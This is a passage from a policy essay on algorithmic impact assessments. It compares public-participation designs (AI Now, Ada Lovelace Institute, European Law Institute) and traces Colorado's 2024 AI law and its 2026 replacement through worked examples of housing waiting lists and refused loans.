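Publication is also limited. Public authorities must enter a summary of their findings in an EU database, though police and migration authorities use a section closed to the public. Banks and insurers only have to notify the regulator. CECU (2025), a Spanish consumer organisation, asks in its policy brief for public results, regulators with the resources to review them, and assessments that can halt a deployment. Companies can reasonably protect trade secrets and details that would help fraudsters, but a bank could publish its ratings and reasons without revealing the model.

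The law is also weak on participation. The law firm Timelex notes in *Unlocking Ethical AI* that public-sector deployers are only "encouraged" to consult the groups a system is likely to affect. CECU's *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025) treats discussion with those groups as an essential part of the assessment. The bank's ratings depend on facts that applicants know best. Without talking to disabled applicants, the assessor might never learn that step-free homes are so scarce in the area that someone who loses one may wait years for another. This is a reason to consult them even if a small lender can't organise a consultation for every model and an expert in discrimination law may spot more than a public meeting would.

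## The case for public notice, comment and challenge by those affected

Suppose a city wants to buy software that ranks the 5,000 households on its waiting list for public housing. The software estimates need partly from records of stays in homeless shelters. A family that has spent a year on friends' sofas could immediately point out the flaw, because they have been homeless the whole time and no shelter has a record of them.

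Supporters of public participation want people like this family to hear about the software before the city buys it, comment on it, and have a way to challenge the outcome. They argue that officials and engineers rarely live with the decisions they automate, so they can miss things that residents know. They also argue that in a democracy, residents have a claim to some say in how their city treats them, even if they know nothing that an expert doesn't.

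Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, take an example from environmental law. Assessors for a highway in Corpus Christi, Texas, failed to anticipate that the road would further segregate a historically Black neighbourhood. The residents later reached a settlement worth millions of dollars with the Federal Highway Administration. Reisman and colleagues think assessors often make this kind of mistake because their predictions about social effects tend to reflect the dominant culture.

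### AI Now's proposal, stage by stage

Reisman and colleagues wrote their proposal for the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, and meant it for public agencies. They thought Europe's data protection assessments fell short because agencies didn't have to publish them or let outside researchers examine the systems.

Their process starts before the agency signs a contract, when it can still negotiate or decline. It applies however the agency gets the software, because rules that cover only purchases would miss many systems. The data analysis company Palantir donated its platform to the New Orleans police, which made it less visible to the city council. Seattle's police acquired a surveillance drone through a federal grant, and private foundations paid for police surveillance technology in New York and Los Angeles.

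The agency then makes four disclosures in a fixed order. It first publishes its definition of an "automated decision system", then describes each system it has or wants, including the purpose, reach and timetable. Third, it publishes its own assessment of possible errors, bias and harm, with a plan for dealing with them. Finally, it explains how outside researchers can study the system after launch. The agency should talk to the communities concerned while writing the assessment, before the formal comments begin.

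During the comment period, anyone can question these disclosures or offer new evidence. The agency may take comments on everything together or on each disclosure in turn. Taking them in turn would let residents point out that the housing software was missing from the list before officials had spent months assessing something else.

If the agency doesn't fix a problem, people can challenge it before an oversight body or in court. They might argue that the agency hid a system, accepted a vendor's excessive claims of secrecy, or failed to address an important concern. Reisman and colleagues included this stage because they feared that agencies would otherwise treat the assessment as a formality. They wanted a successful challenge to be able to stop an agency from using a system that "fails to benefit affected communities".

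That phrase would be hard for a court to apply. The housing software might move families with shelter records up the list and families staying on other people's sofas down it. Both groups belong to the affected community, so a judge would have to decide whose benefit counted. A court could settle a challenge over a missing disclosure much more easily.

The agency has to renew the assessment regularly, perhaps every two years, with new periods for comment and challenge. If little has changed, a brief update is enough. Renewal matters most to people who missed the first round because they didn't yet know the software would affect them.

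Reisman and colleagues want qualified researchers to get access to the software soon after launch, for example within six months. They don't expect the public to test it, but communities could suggest researchers they trust and help choose the questions. The researchers would publish their findings, and the agency would keep a public log of who had access.

### What counts as a system, and what counts as a secret

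An agency that defines automated decision systems too broadly would have to assess even a spell-checker used on meeting notes, while too narrow a definition could leave out the software that assigns children to schools. Reisman and colleagues would let each agency write a definition to suit its work, so a housing department might cover any tool that scores or ranks households. They warn against copying definitions that cover only the profiling of individuals, because some predictive policing software makes predictions about places. They also want the definition to include the training data and the people who interpret the results.

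An agency could abuse this freedom by leaving out its most awkward system. As a safeguard, every agency must publish its definition, even if it believes it has no such systems, and the definition is open to comment and challenge. But residents can object to an omission only if they have heard of the system.

Reisman and colleagues doubt that a vendor has a legitimate commercial interest in hiding the existence of a system, an agency's reason for acquiring it, or the results of the agency's assessment. The agency should settle what the vendor must disclose before it signs, while the vendor still wants the contract. At a minimum, the vendor should waive any trade secrecy claim over how it tested the system, how well the system performed and whether it treats some groups worse. This requirement would also give an advantage to vendors that are willing to be open. Researchers can often study a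 system without its source code, using inputs, outputs and simple information about the algorithm.

The bargaining works best when several vendors compete for the city's money. It works less well for a gift, because the city can't threaten to withhold payment.

Reisman and colleagues report no trial of the whole process, but they offer some evidence that openness matters. After a journalist revealed Palantir's work in New Orleans, the mayor's office let the contract expire. Reisman and colleagues argue that an assessment would have exposed the system earlier and might have led the city to reject it. That is plausible, but New Orleans had no formal comment period, so the case is better evidence for publicity than for public comment. Students at the University of Maryland requested records about criminal risk assessment software in all fifty states. The replies varied so much that the students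 struggled to compare them, and they had to explain to some officials what such software was. A published list of systems would have helped both the students and the officials.

### Patients and NHS scans

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Algorithmic impact assessment* (2022) describes a process in which patients would question developers in person. The NHS was planning a National Medical Imaging Platform, a large collection of X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans that companies and researchers could apply to use for building or testing AI. The institute proposed that applicants complete an AIA before they got any data.

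An applicant's team would first spend three to five hours working through a template that asks for the project's best and worst outcomes, who might be harmed and how to prevent that harm. A data access committee would turn away careless applications. Each remaining team would then present its project at a workshop.

The NHS AI Lab, which was running the project, would recruit a paid panel of 25 to 30 patients and members of the public, mainly from groups that such exercises tend to miss. Between 8 and 12 of them would attend each workshop. A facilitator and two independent experts would help them discuss the harms the team had listed and suggest others. An NHS rapporteur would write up the discussion, and the panellists would check the write-up.

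The team would then revise its assessment and return it to the committee, which would also receive the rapporteur's account. If the two differed significantly, the committee could send the team back to do more work or refuse access. The arrangement is clever because the developers don't control the record of what patients told them. In an earlier version, applicants ran their own workshops. The Ada Lovelace Institute dropped that approach partly because developers might play down criticism, and partly because small companies found it hard to recruit patients. One interviewee asked why patients would want to talk to a company nobody had heard of.

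The panellists could influence the decision but not make it. The committee would have at least 11 members, including two patient representatives and a deputy chair from a patients' rights or civil society organisation. If it voted by simple majority, those three would need at least three more votes to block a project. The Ada Lovelace Institute admits that patients might have too little influence. It also points out that the committee would sit inside the NHS, might face political pressure and would have no basis in statute. If the committee refused a project, the company could not use NHS data but could still continue with scans from elsewhere.

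The platform did not exist when the institute published its design. The NHS Transformation Directorate later described a trial of the assessment for access to national imaging data, such as the Covid-19 chest scans, and hoped to show the value of involving patients while developers could still adjust their plans. NHS England's *Governing the use of data for AI*, last edited in February 2026, describes the wider programme as complete but the assessment as still on trial. It gives no results, so it does not show whether a panel ever changed a product or led the committee to refuse one.

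### A month to comment

The European Law Institute's *Model Rules on Impact Assessment of Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) are a draft that legislators could adopt for software used by public authorities. For high-risk systems, an independent board of experts would audit the authority's assessment, with access to the source code and data. The authority would then publish the assessment and the audit, leaving out any secrets, and give the public at least 30 days to comment. It would have to ensure that the people specifically affected could take part, but could choose whether to hold a hearing. Afterwards it would publish a final opinion with reasons.

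Residents would benefit from having the audit, because they wouldn't have to take the city's word for how well the software worked. But families might not be able to comment until the city had paid for the housing software and trained its staff, because the authority's assessment has to include the results of final testing. The authority may consult representatives of the public earlier, when it decides what to assess, but it doesn't have to.

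The European Law Institute also wants authorities to review each system after six months and then every two years. Unlike AI Now, it doesn't require a new public consultation each time.

Authorities would complete a questionnaire modelled on Canada's to decide which systems need an assessment. In one sample question, an authority lowers its risk score by one point if it has consulted affected communities about its definition of fairness. The weights are only illustrative, but the score would fall even if everyone the authority consulted had objected.

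The public would have more power after the consultation. People with a sufficient interest could complain that an authority had not assessed a system properly, and an independent supervisory authority would normally have three months to answer. If it rejected the complaint or failed to reply, the complainants could go to court. The supervisory authority could also order a system stopped, or ask a court to stop it, but only if the assessment was missing or improper and a recommendation had already failed.

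One provision would let people challenge an individual decision if software had made or supported it without a proper assessment. This would be especially useful to the family on the sofa, who could contest their own place on the list without having to challenge the whole system.

### Pilots with communities

Data & Society's Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab, which opened in May 2023, develops ways of assessing systems through "prolonged engagement" with the people they may affect. In one pilot, community members tried to provoke bad answers from a chatbot for survivors of gender-based violence. In another, community organisations helped assess a city government's trial of object-detection software. The lab's other projects include a data-centre assessment led by local communities and an investigation of algorithmic pay discrimination in which workers collect and analyse the data.

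The workers have an advantage over people who comment on an official's draft, because they choose what to measure. They may notice that two drivers get different pay for the same trip, which their employer has no reason to look for. But choosing what to measure doesn't give them control over the system, and Data & Society doesn't report in its summary of the pilots whether participants could block anything or what the developers changed.

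| Design | Who takes part | When | Their power | Reported changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reisman and colleagues | Anyone, with help from researchers | Before purchase, then at each renewal | Comment, and a challenge that could stop the system | None; a proposal |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | A paid panel of patients and the public | Before developers get NHS data | Question developers and advise a committee that can refuse access | None |
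| European Law Institute | Anyone, especially people the system affects | After an expert audit | Comment, get a reasoned reply, complain and sue | None; a proposal |
| Data & Society | Community groups and workers | Varies; in one case, during a city's trial | Test systems and gather evidence | None in the lab's summary |

### Participation is not accountability

Watkins and colleagues accept that public comments can change what an agency does, and that an assessment needs some participation to be legitimate. But they object that people can take part fully without gaining any power over the organisation. They identify three further dangers, all of which could arise with the housing software.

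Consultation can be merely for show. The city might hold a public meeting and then buy the software it had already chosen. Consultation can also harm the vulnerable people who take part. Homeless families might describe the worst months of their lives to strangers, and the vendor might use their stories to improve a product they wanted the city to reject. Consultation can also expose people to exploitation. If the minutes revealed which tenants had relatives staying with them, a landlord could evict those tenants for overcrowding.

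The process can also favour people who already have influence. Organisations tend to recognise groups as "stakeholders" partly because those groups have power over them, so they may invite a landlords' association but not families sleeping on other people's sofas. Opponents can manipulate a badly designed comment procedure to discredit the consultation.

The European Law Institute doesn't dispute the point about power. Its rules leave the decision to the authority's discretion, and it stresses that an assessment "results in a report and not a licence". Under these rules, the city could read the family's comment, reply that shelter records were the best data available, and go ahead.

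### Payment, timing and a duty to respond

Supporters of participation propose funding some of the work it requires. The Ada Lovelace Institute would pay every panellist, though it concedes that the money might not fully reflect their work. Payment makes attending easier for people who would have to miss a shift. Reisman and colleagues warn that relying on outside scrutiny could become an "unfunded tax" on researchers and communities, and suggest setting aside public money for auditors or funding an independent oversight body to support them.

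The workload could still be heavy. If 24 teams a year applied for NHS scans and ten panellists attended each workshop, each member of a 30-person panel would attend

24 × 10 ÷ 30 = 8 workshops a year.

With 100 applications, the figure would be about 33. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests that similar projects could eventually share a workshop, which would save time overall but leave less time for each product's problems.

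People who are involved early have more chance of changing the design but less to react to. The family could object to the use of shelter records only once somebody had proposed using them. Ideally, the Ada Lovelace Institute would hold a second workshop before launch, where participants could judge whether the system should go ahead, and would consult them again once it was in use. This would go well beyond the process it proposed to the NHS.

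Consulting the same people over time helps because they can find out what happened to their advice. A standing panel can ask next quarter what the developers changed, while a family that comments once may never hear from the city again. However, long-serving panellists may begin to see things as the organisers do.

A duty to respond is the best of these answers. Under the NHS design, developers would have to show how they had dealt with patients' concerns to a committee that could refuse them the data. Under the European rules, the city would have to publish its reasons. If the city wrote that few homeless families stayed with friends, a charity could check the claim and hold the city to it later. Comments have more effect when somebody other than the developer can judge the reply, so Watkins and colleagues' objection supports joining participation to a forum.

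Affected people have a strong claim to be heard and answered, but they should not have a veto. Families with long shelter records may rightly want the software, and a panel dominated by either those families or people who oppose it could treat the other group unjustly. Someone accountable to both groups has to make the decision.

### Who speaks for a scattered public

The philosopher John Dewey, whom Watkins and colleagues quote, thought the main difficulty was helping a "scattered, mobile and manifold public" to recognise itself. Families who sleep on other people's sofas move often, miss letters and may not call themselves homeless.

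Suppose 500 of the 5,000 households live this way and 1% of them comment, compared with 4% of the other 4,500. The city would receive 5 comments from the first group and 180 from the rest. The group with the most to lose would make up a tenth of the list but less than 3% of the comments. An official who ranked concerns by how often people raised them would put the shelter records near the bottom. Officials should therefore consider what comments reveal, not just how many there are, and seek out the people who haven't replied.

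A panel has a similar problem. If a medical imaging tool failed for 1 patient in 100, a workshop of ten people chosen at random would have only about a 10% chance of including one of them:

1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 10%.

The Ada Lovelace Institute would improve on this by recruiting from groups that usually go unheard, and its committee could invite people with relevant experience to its meetings. But the same 30 people can't have first-hand experience of every condition a developer might build a tool for.

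Organisations can speak for people who can't easily organise themselves. The European Law Institute would let any non-governmental organisation that met certain legal conditions bring complaints and court cases. This would help the families a great deal if the organisation knew about them. A charity that runs shelters would be an obvious representative for homeless people, but the people it knows best are those the software already counts.

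Outsiders sometimes bring a public together by turning scattered harms into a public issue. Watkins and colleagues cite as examples ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and Buolamwini and Gebru's tests of face-analysis services, but add that most issues never attract this much attention.

### What people would need to know

AI Now and the European Law Institute focus on notice to the general public. Seattle showed that a city can do this fairly simply when it began publishing a list of its surveillance technologies in an accessible format, although by March 2018 it had not started the fuller reports it owed on technology already in use. A list helps journalists and campaigners, but a family is unlikely to check a city website for software it has never heard of.

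So the city would need to write to each household as well. A useful letter would explain:

- that software helped rank the household, and what staff did with the ranking;
- which records it used, and which relevant facts it couldn't see;
- where the household came on the list, and the main reasons;
- how to correct a record or contest the ranking, by what date, and who could help for free;
- where to find a plain summary of the assessment, including how the software treats different groups.

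The family needs the information about groups because it can't see a pattern from its own result alone. Reisman and colleagues illustrate this with New York's "stop and frisk" policy, under which police stopped and searched people in the street. Someone given an explanation of one stop would not have learned that over 80% of the people stopped were Black or Latino men. Similarly, a family that learned only that it was 3,900th on the list might assume that 3,899 households were worse off.

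The city could reasonably withhold the exact weights if applicants might use them to cheat. It would still have to mention the shelter records, because the family can't object to their use without knowing about it. The city should also notify families before it allocates the next flats. It should do so by text message or through schools and clinics as well as by post, because the families it most needs to reach have no fixed address.

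## The case against compulsory assessment

In 2024 Colorado passed a law requiring companies that used AI to help decide about a loan, a job or a home to tell the people affected, explain any refusal, and assess the AI for discrimination. In May 2026, before these duties had begun, legislators dropped the assessments but kept a version of the notice and explanation requirements.

Two groups that otherwise agree on little oppose compulsory assessment. Businesses and some legislators object that it is expensive, that companies can't tell what would satisfy the law, and that it regulates documents rather than results. Some critics of the industry object that it lets companies decide what counts as compliance, and that it gives legitimacy to systems that nobody should use.

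### What Colorado required in 2024

Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered AI that was a substantial factor in decisions about education, work, credit, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services. It required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", which it defined as unlawful differences in treatment or impact based on characteristics such as race, age or disability.

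A deployer also had to complete an impact assessment at least once a year, and within 90 days of any substantial modification. It had to cover:

- the system's purpose, intended uses, setting and benefits;
- any known or reasonably foreseeable risk of discrimination, and what the deployer had done about it;
- the kinds of data the system took in, and what it produced;
- the kinds of data the deployer had used to customise it, if any;
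- the measures the deployer used to judge its performance and limitations;
- what the deployer told people about it;
- how the deployer monitored it after launch, and what safeguards it offered.

The state's attorney general could demand and check the assessment, but the law exempted it from open records requests, so the public couldn't see it. Deployers only had to publish a summary of the kinds of system they used and how they managed the risks. Firms with fewer than 50 staff didn't have to write an assessment if they used the system as its developer intended, didn't train it on their own data, and passed on any comparable assessment by the developer. Banks were exempt if their regulators already imposed equivalent rules.

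Metcalf and colleagues would recognise an outside forum here, though one that saw an assessment only if it asked.

### Expensive, vague and aimed at documents

Much of the cost of an assessment doesn't depend on how many people the system judges. If an assessment costs $60,000 a year, a lender with 100,000 applications pays 60 cents for each, while a lender with 1,000 pays $60. The small lender would struggle to pass that on to customers who could go to the large one. Colorado's exemption would have protected the smallest firms, so the burden would have been heaviest for those with slightly more than 50 staff.

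The complaint about vagueness is also a serious one. Colorado told lenders to take reasonable care but didn't tell them how large a gap between groups was too large. The law named twelve characteristics. If a lender tested for a gap on each of them, using the common 5% threshold for statistical significance, it could easily find one by chance. For a model that treated every group alike, and with independent tests, the probability of at least one false alarm would be

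1 − 0.95^12 ≈ 46%.

The lender would then have to decide whether it had "discovered" discrimination, which it had to report to the attorney general within 90 days. A statistician could suggest a stricter threshold, but the lender couldn't know whether the attorney general would accept it.

Lenders also don't usually know an applicant's religion or genetic history, which were on the list. The law asked only for what was "reasonably known by or available to the deployer", so lenders didn't have to collect sensitive data, but they could also say very little about the groups they had the least information on.

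Officials can correct vagueness, though, and the attorney general had the power to write rules on what an assessment must contain. Vagueness also isn't unique to assessments. The replacement law depends on whether software "materially influences" a decision, and businesses are already arguing about that. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked Colorado on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce to narrow a draft rule on when to presume such influence. Crenshaw also complained that the state had published no quantitative analysis of what the new rules would cost. It is reasonable to ask for one, and advocates of compulsory assessments should have to supply one too.

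The last business objection is that a law should punish bad results rather than poor paperwork. A lender could complete all seven parts of Colorado's assessment and still turn away too many disabled people. Another could break the law by renewing its assessment late, even if its model treated applicants fairly. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) says the law's replacement shifts the focus from the technology to its real-world outcomes.

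That description is generous. The 2024 law did include a duty of care against discrimination, which was aimed at results, but legislators removed it along with the assessments. They replaced them mostly with notices and records. Punishing a bad result also requires measuring it, and the new law doesn't make anyone do that.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* does improve the rules on liability. A court that finds unlawful discrimination divides the fault between developer and deployer according to what each did wrong. The bill generally voids contract terms that make one party cover liability for the other's discrimination. These rules address much of the problem British MPs and peers identified, in which developers pass liability to customers who can't see how the product works.

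### When companies define compliance

Selbst feared that companies would turn a duty to assess their algorithms into a formality, as employers had done with discrimination law. Lauren Edelman called this "legal endogeneity" because the law gets its content from the organisations it is supposed to control. Edelman and colleagues studied about a thousand federal discrimination rulings from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly deferred to employers' policies and grievance procedures without asking whether they worked.

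Shauhin Talesh found that legislators did something similar in California, where they wrote carmakers' own schemes for settling disputes with buyers of defective cars into the state's consumer protection law. Ari Waldman argues that the same thing is now happening in privacy, where companies offer policies, training and completed impact assessments as proof that they obey the law, whether or not these make anyone's data safer.

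In Edelman's history, judges took decades to accept internal procedures as evidence of compliance. Under Colorado's 2024 law, such procedures would have counted from the start. If a deployer had completed its assessment and met its other duties under the law, the attorney general would have had to start by presuming that it had taken reasonable care. A company that found and corrected a violation itself could also have defended itself by showing that it followed a recognised risk management framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

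The presumption was limited, since the attorney general could rebut it with evidence and it didn't apply when somebody else sued the company for discrimination. But the attorney general would have needed evidence about the system's results, which would have come mainly from the company's own assessment.

The replacement is better in this respect because complying with it is no defence to a breach of any other law. But it still leaves companies a lot to interpret. A person who has been refused can ask for human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and the companies will be the first to decide what that means. After an October 2026 hearing on the draft rules, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) reported its lawyer's testimony that many of the rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility for harm.

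Legal endogeneity is a stronger argument against rewarding companies for completing an assessment than against requiring one. Colorado could have kept the duty to complete an assessment and deleted the presumption of reasonable care that comes with compliance.

### Two years of postponement

Governor Jared Polis signed the 2024 law with reservations and urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, according to the National Law Review. It was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. Legislators failed to agree on amendments in their regular 2025 session and again in a special session that August, when they instead postponed the date to 30 June 2026.

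In April 2026 xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, sued over the law. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) reports that xAI claimed parts of the law violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection, and that the US Justice Department asked to join the case. The attorney general agreed to delay enforcement and filed a joint motion with xAI, which the court granted on 27 April. The order, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), barred the attorney general from enforcing the law against anything that happened up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction. It also covered any law that replaced the 2024 one in that legislative session.

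Four days later, legislators introduced the replacement. It passed the Senate by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on 14 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, told CBS News (2026) that the first had been "pretty aggressive" and that he may have been a little ahead of his time.

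The new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, but it isn't clear when the state can enforce it. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that enforcement was still suspended in October. The repeal may have removed the basis for some or all of xAI's claims, but it didn't end the federal government's interest. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reported that a Trump administration proposal in July cited Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed.

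Replacing assessments with notices didn't settle the argument about cost, and businesses are still complaining. The attorney general's department published draft rules on 6 October and promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw replied that such a promise isn't binding, and asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of the duties. Technology and banking groups also wanted the rules changed, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

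Colorado's experience is good evidence that a duty to complete assessments is politically fragile. But no company ever had to complete one under the state's 2024 law, so Colorado's experience can't show whether the assessments would have found anything.

### Who wanted the change

The repeal had support from civil society groups as well as business. When a Senate committee heard witnesses on 5 May, supporters of the new bill included the American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado, the Colorado Cross-Disability Coalition, the Community Economic Defense Project, the Colorado Technology Association and the state's hospitals. The Colorado Chamber of Commerce wanted amendments, as did two trade unions, Consumer Reports, and Serena Oduro of Data & Society, who had written about what assessment laws should require. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026) lists no witness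 who opposed the bill outright.

The committee's staff recorded the witnesses' positions but not their reasons. Civil rights groups may have thought that a usable right to human review would help people more than a document they could never read. Or they may have backed the best bill they could get, given a pending federal lawsuit and a governor who had disliked the old law from the start. Their support shows that they preferred this bill to the likely alternatives, but not that they preferred it to a working assessment law.

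EPIC objected to the loss of the duty of care, risk management programmes, impact assessments and reports to the attorney general. It also pointed out that many industries likely to use such software are exempt from the new duties.

### One refused loan under each law

Suppose a non-bank lender in Colorado with 200 staff uses a model like the European mortgage bank's, which treats disability benefits as unstable income. A woman who lives partly on these benefits applies for $20,000 to buy a van that can carry her wheelchair. She could afford the repayments, but the lender rejects her application.

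| | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | The lender tells her about the software, its purpose and how to contact the lender | The lender gives notice that it uses such software; a prominent link or posting is enough |
| After the refusal | The principal reasons, the software's contribution, and the types and sources of data | Within 30 days, a plain description of the decision and the software's role; details of the data on request |
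| If she objects | She can correct wrong data and appeal, with human review if technically feasible | She can correct wrong data and get human review if commercially reasonable |
| Attorney general | Can demand the assessment; must hear within 90 days if the lender discovers discrimination | Can enforce the duties, normally after giving the lender 60 days to put things right |
| The public | A summary on the lender's website | The lender's notices, plus statewide counts of enforcement actions in 2028 and 2029 |

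The 2024 law had both assessments and individual rights, so the change is not a swap of one for the other, as people often describe it. The applicant loses some protection but gains a little from the new law's stricter definition of human review. The reviewer must be trained and have the authority to reverse the decision, must look at the primary evidence, and must not simply defer to the software. A reviewer who read the letter awarding the applicant her benefits might see that the income was secure and approve the loan.

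Her right to correct the data wouldn't help, because the data correctly show that she receives disability benefits. The model wrongly treated those benefits as unreliable, and the new law gives her no right to correct a prediction or a score.

She would probably learn the reasons for the refusal under either law, since federal credit law already entitles her to them. The lender can combine the federal notice with Colorado's if it adds the required information about the software, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law* (2026). A rejected job applicant has no general federal right to reasons, so she loses more when a description of the software's role replaces the "principal reasons".

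Each design would miss harms that the other might catch. The 2024 assessment covered only discrimination. If the software had confused the applicant with a bankrupt stranger of the same name, an assessor could have written a good report without finding the error, whereas the applicant could have had it corrected within weeks. The 2026 law does nothing for people who don't complain, and it excludes technology used for fraud prevention. If the lender's fraud software had blocked her application, she might have had no right to an explanation or a review. Disabled people who never apply because they expect to be refused would not be counted under either law.

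The state's legislators gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year of enforcement, assuming the work would need two extra days a week of one person's time. Only the department can enforce the new duties, as was true of the old ones.

### Why one refusal doesn't reveal a pattern

Suppose 10,000 creditworthy people apply to this lender each year, and 500 of them live partly on disability benefits. The model wrongly refuses 150 of those on benefits (30%) and 950 of the rest (10%).

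An even-handed model that wrongly refused 10% of everyone would still turn down 50 people on benefits. They would get the same letter as the woman who wanted the van, so she can't tell from hers whether the lender's model is even-handed. To find out, she would need to know how many people on benefits applied, how many of them the lender approved, and the same two figures for everyone else, but her rights extend only to her own file.

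The lender's reviewers see more cases, but they see a biased sample. People who are ill, short of money or used to being refused may be less likely to ask for a review. Suppose 2% of the wrongly refused people on benefits ask, and 6% of the others. The reviewers would handle 3 cases from the first group and 57 from the second. People on benefits would make up

3 ÷ 60 = 5%

of the reviews, which is exactly their share of the creditworthy applicants. A manager who checked the log for signs of discrimination would find none.

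Even if the reviewers did their job perfectly and reversed all 60 refusals, the lender would still have wrongly refused 147 of the 500 people on benefits (29.4%) and 893 of the other 9,500 (9.4%). The gap would still be 20 percentage points.

An analyst with all the lender's records could find that gap much more easily. The analyst would still have to estimate which refused applicants were creditworthy, because they never got the chance to repay, but could compare applicants with similar incomes, debts and payment histories. The 2024 law required deployers to check every year that their systems weren't causing discrimination, which would have given this lender a reason to look for the gap.

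Outsiders could sometimes assess a lender's algorithm instead of the lender. A disability charity could collect refusal letters from its members, or an applicant could sue under the state's discrimination law and ask the court to make the lender produce its data. Both routes depend on somebody first suspecting a pattern.

On the same figures, a $60,000 assessment that led the lender to correct the model would prevent 100 wrongful refusals a year, at $600 each. That looks cheap when the applicant would otherwise go without transport. If the assessor missed the gap, or the lender ignored the finding, the money would be wasted. Businesses and their opponents are therefore arguing less about the price than about how often assessments work.

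### Congress and California

Senator Ron Wyden and his allies have been trying to pass an Algorithmic Accountability Act since 2019. Since 2022, the bill has mainly covered companies with more than $50 million in annual revenue or data on more than a million people, plus smaller developers that supply them. This partly answers the objection about small firms. The bill would also give the public more information than Colorado's 2024 law did, through the repository of summaries at the Federal Trade Commission. The 2019, 2022 and 2023 versions expired without becoming law, and the 2025 version will also expire unless Congress passes it by 3 January 2027.

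California has kept compulsory assessments. Its risk assessment regulations, made under the state's consumer privacy law, took effect in January 2026. A business must weigh the risks to people's privacy against the benefits before it starts certain activities, including using automated technology for significant decisions such as hiring. It has until the end of 2027 to assess activities already under way. From April 2028, businesses must send the state's privacy agency basic information about their assessments and a signed statement that they completed them. The agency can demand the full assessments, but the public has no right to see them.

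California's rules cover fewer businesses than Colorado's new law. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that California's privacy law applies only to businesses that have revenue above roughly $28 million, handle the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or make more than half their money from selling or sharing data. Colorado's law has no size threshold. For California's rules on automated decisions to apply, the technology must also "substantially replace" human judgement. Colorado's law would cover a hiring filter whose ranking strongly influenced recruiters, but California's rules would not if the recruiters actually studied each application and had the authority to overrule the filter.

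The woman who wanted the van might get little help from California's rules, because the state's privacy law exempts personal information that a federal financial privacy statute already covers. The rules suit the hiring filter better. From 1 January 2027, a California employer must generally let applicants opt out of automated decisions or appeal to a human. It can avoid this if it uses the filter only to judge ability to do the job, and the filter works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. An employer that relied on this exception would be wise to test the filter first. New York City has a narrower rule that requires a bias audit of hiring software.

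California may show what companies do when a state makes them write assessments that its regulator can ask to read, a question Colorado left open. There won't be much evidence before 2028.

### Whether to use the system at all

Every law discussed so far is based mostly on the assumption that an organisation will use the system. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale distinguishes a first wave of work on algorithmic accountability, which tries to improve existing systems, from a second wave, which asks whether anyone should use them at all. Critics in the second wave worry that an assessment makes a bad system easier to defend, because officials can point to the completed document and the debate moves from whether to use the system to how to adjust it.

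A state benefits office might buy software sold as a way to detect lying in claimants' voices. The vendor might show that the software's error rates are the same for men and women and for every racial group. The office could then complete all seven parts of Colorado's 2024 assessment, including a section on the benefits of catching fraud. None of the parts required the office to consider whether a voice reveals lying, whether a cheaper method would work as well, or whether a government should treat people this way, so an assessor who found no discrimination would have had no other problem to report.

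In the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026), Nicole Ozer and Brady Hirsch argue that too many state leaders accept claims about the public benefits of AI and go straight to planning how to introduce it. They want every agency to follow a consistent process that begins with deciding whether to use AI at all. The benefits office would then have to define its problem before considering the vendor's solution. If most wrong payments came from a confusing form, it could rewrite the form.

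The objection that assessments legitimize harmful systems is hard to test, because nobody can easily observe how often an assessment persuades officials to keep a system they would otherwise have dropped. If an office had already decided to buy the voice software, writing a poor assessment of it would do no extra damage. The danger is greater when officials are undecided, or when a judge is inclined to trust a long document.

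Refusing a system also takes evidence, and an assessor might discover that the voice software performs no better than guessing. So the objection is to assessments that can't end in a refusal. European legislators banned some uses of AI and required assessments for some of the others. Under California's regulations, the goal of a risk assessment is to restrict or prohibit an activity whose risks to privacy outweigh its benefits. This comes closer to Ozer and Hirsch's question than anything in either Colorado law, but the business does the weighing, and it may count its own profits among the benefits.

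## Do assessments find the harms people suffer?

A $60,000 assessment is worth the money only if the assessor spots the wrongful refusals. Little evidence exists on how often assessors succeed, and much of it comes from a few well-studied cases. In one, a company paid for an assessment of its part in mass violence and then published the result.

### Facebook in Myanmar

About 650,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, fled from Myanmar to Bangladesh to escape violence. The UN's human rights chief strongly suspected that the violence included genocide, and critics accused Facebook of playing a key role by letting people spread hatred on its platform. Facebook hired BSR, a nonprofit consultancy with more than 250 member companies, to assess its effects on human rights in Myanmar. Between May and September 2018, BSR's staff visited the country twice and consulted about 60 people. Facebook commented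 on the work before BSR finalised it, but BSR kept editorial control.

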